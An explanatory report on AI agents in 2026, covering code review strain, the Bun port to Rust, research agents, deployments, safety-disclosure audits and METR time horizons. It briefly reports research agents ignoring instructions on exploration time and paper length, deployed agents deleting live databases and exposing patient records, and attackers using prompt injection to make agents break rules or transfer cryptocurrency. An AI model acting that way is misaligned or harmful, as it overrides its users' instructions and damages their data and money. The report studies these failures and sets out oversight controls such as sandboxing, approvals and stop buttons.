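If code (X) and human work (H) both start at 1, output (Y) is also 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%, and tripling it raises output by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. Past a certain point, a company would gain more from speeding up its reviews than from a faster coding agent.

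He and colleagues observed this bottleneck develop at one company, where the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, doubling each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

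The company saw no obvious drop in quality, since the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat. But the total number of pull requests grew, so the number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

Public projects show a similar strain on review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of the agent-written pull requests it examined in popular GitHub projects had no recorded review, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. Reviewing AI-generated code may also take people longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

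Demirer and colleagues found a broad rise in new apps across four marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for internal use, where an agent could still save time.

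### Does a better model finish more work?

The US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, which made it possible to compare the same developers' work with and without the model. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked 297 Fable 5 users, who mostly switched to Claude Opus 4.8, a model that scores 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to Fable 5, with a confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

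This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers already merged about 93% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. Hua also found that, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A high merge rate may therefore reflect developers' willingness to accept their own work more than its quality.

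Hua also found that developers who switched to a newer model during 2026 merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, but the interval runs from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. A modest benefit is still possible. None of these comparisons measures the effect of having an agent at all, since nearly everyone in them used one.

### The port of Bun to Rust

The largest gains may come from unusual projects that don't stand out in an average. A prominent example is Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Most of the evidence comes from the people who built Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic owns Bun, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Fable 5 for much of the work.

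According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner divided the rewrite into four streams with 16 Claude agents each. The 64 agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust in about two days, and each set of changes went through two AI reviews for faults before an agent saved it. The new code would not compile into a working program at first, and Claude took roughly 12 more hours to fix about 1,600 compiler errors.

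Bun also had a large test suite that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in, which most new projects lack. Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions and compare the results. An online discussion, *rewriting bun in rust*, quotes passages from his post that describe further checks after the port, including 11 rounds of AI security review and automated tests that fed the program unusual inputs. People reviewed the fixes that came out of the automated tests. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the old one, but this number does not measure how many new bugs the port introduced.

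Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected Claude Code in July 2026 and found that it already contained the Rust version, so the port was running on many users' machines. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, reports that the new version handled memory and connection problems it had with the old one. Neither account measures how much labour the agents saved.

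The pace of half a million lines in two days is a poor guide to other software work, because an expert who had built the original program designed and monitored the process, and the goal was to reproduce existing behaviour. A team building a new product has no old version to compare the agents' work with.

### Scientific and AI research

Research questions have no known answer against which to check an agent's work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw as its scaffolding, had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access to write a paper on each question with almost no human involvement. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months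 on the same questions, reviewed the results.

The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

According to the logs, the agents proposed ideas close to those of the original researchers but wrongly discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

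The agents also stopped with less than half of the model budget spent and hours left. They ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, so neither paper met the conference's formal requirements. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffolding and saw nearly all the same problems, which makes a fault in OpenClaw a less likely cause.

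The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But bias cannot explain the excessive length or the unspent budget. Kirgis and colleagues published logs and reviews so that others could check their judgment, although they withheld the material for the paper that was still private.

Other research agents have done better in blind peer review. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and Intology reported that a paper by its agent Zochi was accepted at a major conference. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of having at least one accepted.

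Agents have beaten human experts at AI research tasks scored by a fixed metric, such as making a small model train faster. In these tasks, an agent can try many changes and keep whatever raises the score. It has no such score to guide it when deciding whether a research question is worth pursuing or which experiment would settle it.

Passing a test may not be enough in other sciences either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) describes a physicist who supervised a coding agent as it wrote scientific software. The software passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one calculation was physically invalid. A mistake like this could mislead other researchers for months, and a reviewer without training in physics might have missed it.

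### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies use agents to develop their own models, but outsiders know about this work mainly from the companies' statements. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. They found no mention of this contribution in Luna's 81-page system card, OpenAI's report on the model and its safety tests.

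A company that says an agent saved several weeks has to estimate how long its staff would have needed without it. Such estimates can be far off, as METR found when it compared developers' beliefs about their own speed with measured times. A more convincing account would list the tasks, the hours people still spent on them and the failed attempts.

A catalogue of public products cannot include work done with unreleased models. Bun's version number changed to that of the Rust release on 17 May 2026, about three weeks before Fable 5 became publicly available, so Anthropic's staff had used the model on a large project before its release. OpenAI's records of Codex also suggest that AI companies' own use is ahead of everyone else's.

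The Bun port suggests that automated engineering can move very quickly when there are good tests. In the two research projects, choosing what to investigate still depended on human judgment in mid-2026, at least for the models that Kirgis and colleagues tried. If AI companies face the same bottleneck, their research would speed up by less than their engineering.

### Customer service, finance and health care

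Pan and colleagues briefly describe agents in these fields, based on interviews in 2025. One agent helps sales staff with customer care. Two others hold spoken conversations, where the main difficulty is responding fast enough. Employees can't check what an agent says on a call before the customer hears it, as they can with a drafted email. A wrong promise about a refund may cost the company money even if an employee corrects it an hour later.

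Most deployed agents avoid this time pressure. Fifteen of the 20 teams ran agents that could work in the background, some of them in hourly or overnight batches. An organisation's own employees were the main users of 52% of surveyed systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Even products that served customers usually supported an expert who checked the final result. These arrangements correspond to the lower and middle autonomy levels.

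In health care, one team uses agents to prepare insurance approval requests and obtain the approvals for clinicians, who still handle treatment themselves. Interviewees described the agent's speed as an advantage where staff are short. The interviews do not establish whether more patients get approval or get it sooner. That would require comparing similar requests with and without the agent, including those the insurer later rejects.

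An agent doing administrative work can still cause serious harm if it has access to sensitive data. Stein cites mistakes by deployed agents that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records and deleted live databases.

The risks of using agents in finance vary widely. An agent that summarises a company's accounts leaves the decision to an analyst, while one with a trading tool can buy and sell directly. Stein catalogued a tool for executing trades that was downloaded mainly in Cyprus. Its downloads show that developers are interested in automated trading, but they don't measure whether the agents make money. Stein also cites cases in which criminals manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

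Shopping errors are often cheaper. If an agent orders shoes in the wrong size, the customer may be able to return them. Perplexity's records of shopping queries don't show how often this happens, because a query can end in a price comparison instead of a purchase. To measure success, a retailer would have to count completed orders, returns and complaints.

### Why some fields adopt agents early

Software had an early advantage because code is highly structured and developers had large amounts of it to train models on. Programming is also digital work that an agent can test itself, and programmers can undo mistakes by using version control to restore earlier code.

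These conditions do not always come together in other work.

| Work | How people learn whether it went well | Whether they can undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a program | Tests, followed by review | Usually, unless the change has damaged live data |
| Answering an open research question | Expert judgment, which may take days | Yes, but the time and computing are lost |
| Requesting insurance approval | The insurer's later decision | Often, though the patient has to wait |
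| Speaking with a customer | The customer's response, or a later complaint | Only partly, because the customer has already heard it |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | The transaction record, almost at once | Rarely |

In cryptocurrency, quick checking is not enough, because the owner can see immediately that money has gone to the wrong account and still have no way to recover it. By contrast, a failed research project does little lasting damage, but an expert has to spend time finding out that it failed.

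Programmers have a further advantage, because they can build the tools that they need. Malo and colleagues argue that agents could extend this ability to other professionals who know their work well. An accountant, for example, might build a small program to match invoices instead of paying for a large accounting package. Malo and colleagues compare the cost of buying software with the cost of building it, which they divide into parts:

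cost of building = writing + checking + moving to the new tool + hosting and maintenance + expected cost of failure.

Suppose a firm pays $4,800 over two years for invoice software. Its own version would cost $500 to write, $1,000 to check, and $2,400 to host and maintain, with no switching cost. If the tool has a 5% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the expected cost of failure is $500, which brings the total to $4,400, slightly less than buying. For payroll software with the same price and chance of failure but a possible loss of $200,000, the expected cost of failure is $10,000, so buying is clearly better. A coding agent that wrote the payroll program for free would save only $500, which wouldn't change the decision.

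Malo and colleagues also cite a sign that customers have started to build their own software. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. But purchased software still gained a larger share of US investment, and the survey does not measure how much the firms would have spent or whether their own tools worked. Small, self-contained jobs such as merging documents are the most likely to move in-house first, because the firm's staff can check the result themselves and a failure does little harm.

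## Audits of what developers disclose about autonomy and safety

A company choosing an agent needs to know which actions it takes without asking, how to stop it and whether anyone has tested it for safety. Studies of how much work agents finish don't cover this, so most customers have to rely on what developers publish. The AI Agent Index, used earlier for its release dates, also audits these disclosures. It found that developers publish far more about what their agents can do than about how they keep them safe.

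### How the audit works

Staufer and colleagues read the documentation, websites, papers and policies for the 30 agents in the 2025 edition of the index. Where they could, they also opened accounts and looked at the interface, but they did not test the agents' behaviour. For example, if a manual states that an agent asks for approval before making a payment, the index records this without a test payment to confirm it.

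The annotators wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. A product marked "None found" under sandboxing could run on an isolated machine that its developer never mentions, or it could have no isolation.

Each annotator covered the same fields for every agent, and a second person reviewed the answers. They resolved discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields. This suggests that they interpreted the fields consistently, though reviewers may be more likely to agree with an answer they are shown than to reach the same answer independently.

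Tests of a foundation model alone generally did not count as tests of the agent, since an agent's tools bring risks of their own.

The annotators found no information for 227 fields, or 17% of the total. About 60% of these fields were in the safety category, which contains only 18% of all fields.

### Autonomy by type of agent

The index rates each product on the five-level scale, from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user can only watch or stop it. Many products cover several levels, so the ratings are ranges.

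| Type | Usual levels | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | L1 to L3 | Carries out a set of actions, then waits for the next message |
| Browser | L4 to L5 | Works through a task with little chance for the user to steer |
| Enterprise, during design | L1 to L2 | Helps the customer choose steps, triggers and limits |
| Enterprise, once running | L3 to L5 | Often starts when an event occurs, with nobody present |

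The two enterprise rows describe different activities: building an agent and running it. An office manager might arrange the steps for handling invoices with suggestions from an AI assistant. The finished agent then starts whenever an invoice arrives by email. The agent's higher rating does not mean that the assistant has become more autonomous.

Some chat products exceed the usual autonomy range for their type. Claude Code operates at L1 to L4, depending on its settings. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation is at L1, but a chat product's deep research feature can reach L3 to L5.

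The evidence behind the rating for browser agents is fairly thin. Staufer and colleagues give Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use as two examples of agents that users cannot easily steer during a task, but the index's website lists Browser Use as an enterprise agent. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry leaves open whether Comet is L4 or L5, because the annotator never saw it ask for approval. An L4 agent would ask before a risky action, so a test purchase might have shown which level applies.

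### Is autonomy rising?

According to the AI Agent Index website, "autonomy levels are rising in parallel" with the pace of releases. The 2025 edition alone cannot establish this, because it rates each product only once, at the end of 2025. The 2024 edition did not record autonomy levels. Rating its 67 systems now would not make the comparison fair, because the 2025 edition includes only products that can reach at least autonomy level L2.

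Release dates suggest, indirectly, that the average new product has not become much more autonomous. Most browser agents came out late, but the two types with higher autonomy, browser and enterprise agents, together made up 58% of the products released before Claude Code and 61% of those released from then on.

This check also depends on products keeping the same level after release, but ChatGPT, for example, gained its agent features later. Researchers would need to rate the same products at launch and again each year. Anthropic's usage logs come closer to this for one product, Claude Code, whose longest turns grew in late 2025. But the logs record how people used the agent, not what Anthropic allowed.

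### Approval, stopping and containment

Staufer and colleagues found that developers make agents ask for approval only before certain kinds of action. Three command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. The browser agents' approach spares users from approving every click, but it can miss harmful actions that involve neither a login nor a payment, such as copying a private message into a public form.

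The table lists how many agents have public documentation for other controls.

| Documented control | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Sandboxing or an isolated virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| A "watch mode" for supervising critical actions | 5 |

Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n have no documented way to stop an agent, even though their agents can run autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, a customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so stopping one faulty agent may interrupt all the others. A stop button also helps only if someone notices the problem, which is less likely when an event triggers the agent at night.

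A documented control may not be active. Claude Code, for example, can isolate the commands it runs from the rest of a computer, but only if the user turns this feature on. The documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise products describes guardrails that customers can set up but no sandboxing. For nine of the 30 agents, the annotators found no documented guardrails.

### How agents identify themselves

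Twenty-one of the 30 agents have no documented default behaviour for telling people that they are AI. Enterprise vendors generally leave this decision to the business that deploys the agent, such as a shop that uses one to answer complaints. Anthropic prohibits people from using Claude to impersonate a human, but this does not ensure that recipients are told they are reading a message from an AI.

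Websites also need to recognise agents, for example to limit automated purchases. A browser identifies itself to each site with a label called a user-agent string. Seven agents publish stable labels and the IP addresses they use, so a site can check both. Six use labels like Chrome's and connect from home or local IP addresses, which makes them look like ordinary visitors.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents that signs its requests cryptographically. OpenAI signs them with a private key, and websites check the signature against a public key. The signature is harder to fake than a label, which anyone can copy, because a forger would need the private key. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, these requests can also carry a generic Chrome-like label, so a site that reads only the label could still mistake the agent for a person.

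Developers disagree about whether agents should follow robots.txt, a file in which a website lists pages that automated crawlers should avoid. Perplexity argues that an agent fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant", so crawler rules should not apply. Website owners could reply that they cannot tell whether a user requested the visit. For 16 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement on robots.txt or other rules for web access.

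Agents can also identify themselves to other agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a communication standard that lets a service publish an "Agent Card" that other software reads to find and use it. Six of the 30 agents support A2A, and all six are enterprise products. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public cards. Companies may use more cards on private networks, which such a search cannot reach.

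### Safety tests and system cards

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields. Enterprise agents had the largest share of empty fields (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields, while Manus and Moonshot's Kimi each had information in one.

One of the eight fields covers known incidents and vulnerabilities, and it may be empty because there are none to report. ChatGPT Agent, for example, could not have filled all eight fields because the annotators found no incidents for it. They found incidents or security concerns for eight agents, so this field could account for up to 22 of the 135 empty fields. Excluding it for every agent would still leave most safety fields empty, at least 113 of 210, or 54% compared with 56% when it is included.

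The index records whether a developer has published something, not whether the tests were good. A filled field can also contain very little information. For Claude Code, four of the eight fields mainly refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it can run on.

Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the annotators found no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers published capability benchmark results for nine agents. They are evidently willing to publish some test results, but more often those that show what a product can do.

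Staufer and colleagues count four systems with agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code seems to be among the four only because the Opus 4.5 card has a section on agentic misuse. The website's list of 30 agents doesn't include a product called Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The number is small on any of these counts, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as exact as four of 30.

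The counts of agents with outside testing also vary. If 23 of the 30 agents have no information on it, seven should have some, but the paper lists only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex with documented third-party tests. The index also describes outside testing of ChatGPT Agent and Breeze, and its entry for Claude Code cites a test by the security company Gray Swan. The count of three may reflect a stricter standard.

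### Why the first edition is not a baseline

Casper and colleagues asked similar questions about the 67 systems in the 2024 edition. The comparison in the table looks like rapid progress. The 2025 figures for testing count the agents left after subtracting the 25 and 23 with no information.

| Public information | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 of 67 (19.4%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
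| Internal safety evaluations | 5 of 67 (7.5%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| External safety evaluations | 6 of 67 (9%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

The percentages more than double in every row, yet the number of systems with published evaluations hardly changes. Most of the formally tested systems in the 2024 edition came from a few large companies. The 2025 edition selected prominent products and dropped academic projects, which would raise the percentages even if no developer had published anything new. The questions also changed. The 2024 edition recorded missing information as "None" or "Unknown", while the 2025 edition distinguished between failing to find information and confirming that none existed.

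The 2025 figure for safety frameworks is also higher because it counts products instead of companies. OpenAI has five entries, Anthropic two and Microsoft one, so these three companies account for eight of the 15 agents if each company's framework covers all its entries. The count therefore does not support the paper's statement that half of the developers publish a framework.

Pessimistic claims have these problems too. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer describes a "widening gap" between deployment and safety evaluation. The 2025 edition shows a gap at the end of that year, but only comparable measurements from two dates could show that it widened.

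### Who is responsible for what an agent does

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, scaffolding, tools and settings, which may come from different companies. Staufer and colleagues illustrate this with three products.

| Product | Model | Scaffolding and tools | Approval of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI requires it at sensitive steps |
| Perplexity Comet | Not established by the index | Perplexity | The index found no requirement |
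| HubSpot Breeze | OpenAI | HubSpot, configured by the customer | On by default, but the customer can change it |

ChatGPT Agent runs in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so the company can see the whole process and limit what the agent can access. The user can take over the browser, and the agent asks for approval before it checks out a shopping cart. The agent can sometimes continue without feedback it has asked for, which is why its rating ranges from L2 to L4.

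OpenAI tested the complete agent for misuse, false statements, unfair bias, cyber capabilities and autonomy, among other risks. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested its biological risks. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution. Few other developers could test a product this fully, because they don't control the model. However, OpenAI cannot control the websites its agent visits. Users also may not expect a chat window that usually answers questions to act on the web.

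Perplexity's Comet runs inside the user's own browser. Its requests appear to come from the user's home, and it may have access to accounts the user is already logged in to. Staufer and colleagues found no sandboxing, no published internal safety results and no third-party tests. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection attacks on Comet. Perplexity has published research on defences against these attacks, but no results for Comet itself.

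According to the index's entry on Comet, users can pause or stop the agent at any time. The paper nevertheless reports that users have no means of involvement while the agent works, which probably means that they cannot steer it. For example, a user can stop the agent after it chooses the wrong hotel but may have to start again to make it choose another.

Perplexity may also offer more control than the index records. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes a prompt that lets users browse manually, allow the agent to act once or let it act automatically, and mentions safeguards for high-stakes actions. But the security vendor Adversa AI's *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks* lists actions taken without approval as a risk of the default consumer settings. Both could be correct, since letting the agent browse is different from approving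 each purchase or message.

Breeze divides responsibility most widely. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the templates and connections to customer records, and the customer fills in the templates and decides what triggers the agent. HubSpot requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

When no single company controls every part of an AI agent, a safety report on any one part could miss a fault. Suppose a furniture company uses HubSpot's Breeze agent, which runs on an OpenAI model, and the agent emails 400 customers an expired discount. OpenAI tested its model without the furniture company's instructions or customer list. HubSpot could not foresee every instruction its customers would write. The furniture company chose the trigger but cannot inspect the model to learn why it offered the discount.

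HubSpot's own disclosures mainly concern security. PacketLabs tested Breeze by trying to break into it, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Adversa AI reports in *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* that PacketLabs found the overall risk was low but that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. Adversa AI also says that customers cannot stop a single running agent, which is consistent with the missing stop control in the index.

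Some of this may have changed since the index's cutoff. Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents*, a trade-site article, reports that HubSpot added "CRM Tool Approval Controls" in March 2026. The feature's name suggests that customers can require approval for changes to their records. Such controls would not show customers how often an agent makes a mistake that a person needs to catch.

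### Do missing documents mean missing safeguards?

Developers can reply that they test more than they publish. A company might show test reports to large customers under a confidentiality agreement, or keep them private because they describe weaknesses attackers could use. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations, and warn that Chinese companies may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. Only one of the five Chinese developers had a public safety framework, but this does not show how carefully the other four test their products.

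The companies had a chance to correct their entries, but few did. The index accepts only public information, so a developer with a good private test would have had to publish it for the index to include it. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence that it has no test.

Most developers withhold more than the concern about attackers justifies. A company could name its testers, the risks they examined and the version of the product without describing an unfixed weakness. Without at least that information, customers cannot tell a carefully tested agent from an untested one.

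Enterprise vendors can also reply that they report on safety through security certification. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standards, while 25 had no published internal safety results. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page, for example, lists an AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and two security guides from the non-profit OWASP.

Certification provides evidence about matters such as who can read stored data, which may matter more to a bank choosing an agent than a test of whether the model could help build a weapon. Certification can therefore explain some of the empty safety fields for enterprise products. But an auditor can confirm that a company protects its customer records without checking whether its agent changes the wrong record, so certificates do not replace tests of what an agent does with its tools.

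Publishing more documents would not necessarily solve the problem. Casper and colleagues chose not to rank developers partly because companies might publish superficial documents to improve their score. Counting filled fields creates a similar incentive, because a vague sentence about guardrails counts as much as a detailed test report.

### Transparency since the 2025 edition

The index's newest figures describe products as of December 2025, so its count of system cards may be out of date. Newer cards can also omit information about autonomous work that readers would want, as OpenAI's card for Luna apparently did.

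Model developers have become less transparent on average, according to the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they publish about their models. The index, cited in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for scientific research, found that developers revealed least about training data and computing power. It covers the companies that supply models to most agents, but their declining transparency does not show that agent builders publish fewer safety tests.

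*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) proposes what developers and customers should record. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for it wanted companies to keep an inventory of their agents, because thousands could come into use without a clear owner. They also wanted a card for each agent listing its tools, its autonomy level and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. These cards would help people decide whether to trust an agent, whereas the A2A cards help software find one.

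*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a short "Auditability Card" that developers could publish with claims about safety or readiness for use. It also notes that when several companies run parts of an agent, each may hold only part of the record of what happened, a problem that no single company's card can solve. To find out why the furniture company's agent sent the expired discount, investigators might need records from OpenAI, HubSpot and the furniture company. Researchers don't yet know how to reach a joint verdict without giving any one company the complete record.

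## Controlled tests of ability, reliability and security

Developers' documents describe how an agent should behave, while in a controlled test researchers give the agent a set task, record what it does and repeat the run under the same conditions. In the best-known series of tests, which covers software work, the length of task that leading models can complete grew from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week by late 2026. Agents do less well on tasks that call for judgment. In a large public competition, attackers made every kind of agent they faced break its rules.

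### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, which ran the developer trials described earlier, rates models by their time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because benchmark scores are hard to translate into real work.

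METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results that the organisation updates from time to time, explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where there are no reliable timings. Each model then attempts every task six times, using scaffolding that gives it tools. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. A simple way to write such a curve is

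p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The model would then succeed 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

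The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of older models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
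| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so its current figures for the older models may differ slightly from these.

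The newest figure is less precise. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### How fast the horizon is growing

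Estimates of the doubling time differ mostly because they start from different dates. The first three rows of the table use METR's estimates from January 2026, and the last uses the figure Faisal reports from the November update. The yearly growth follows from the doubling time.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
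| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

GPT-6 Astra came out about nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours. From that starting point, the three January trends predict a horizon of about 14, 23 and 45 hours for a leading model nine months later. A 40-hour week is closest to the fastest trend. But the interval for Opus 4.5 was wide, and METR changed its tasks in between, so this comparison is not enough to tell which trend is right. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

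Errors in the human timings affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the timings could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The trend would change if the error differed between easy and hard tasks, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

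The known errors also bias the horizons in opposite directions. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR believes its timings are longer than an expert already in the job would need, because the people it hires are new to the project, as a new employee or freelance contractor would be.

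### Why the strongest models are hard to measure

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of such tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

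The long tasks also had the weakest human timings. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest. Paying skilled programmers to spend several days on a test is expensive, and some would give up before the end.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. These raise the limit of what METR can measure, but their lengths are again estimates. The figure of "about a working week" is therefore better evidence that horizons have kept growing than of their exact length.

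### Running time and permission

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, because they take fewer steps and look up less. But an agent with a ten-minute horizon could run all night if given a thousand ten-minute jobs. METR would still count these as ten-minute tasks, since a manager could divide them among a thousand people.

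An agent's time horizon also does not determine what it is allowed to do. A bank could let the most capable model on METR's list read accounts but not move money. The "deployment overhang" that Anthropic inferred from its usage logs refers to this difference between what models can do and what people let them do.

### How errors add up over a long task

If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, as in the earlier example of an agent that gets 98% of its steps right. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 100 steps 80% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

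A small improvement in reliability can greatly extend what an agent can do. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises success on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

Real agents differ from this model because they can notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate corrects nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it again completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. However, agents cannot correct every mistake. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may be unable to restore it, even if it notices immediately.

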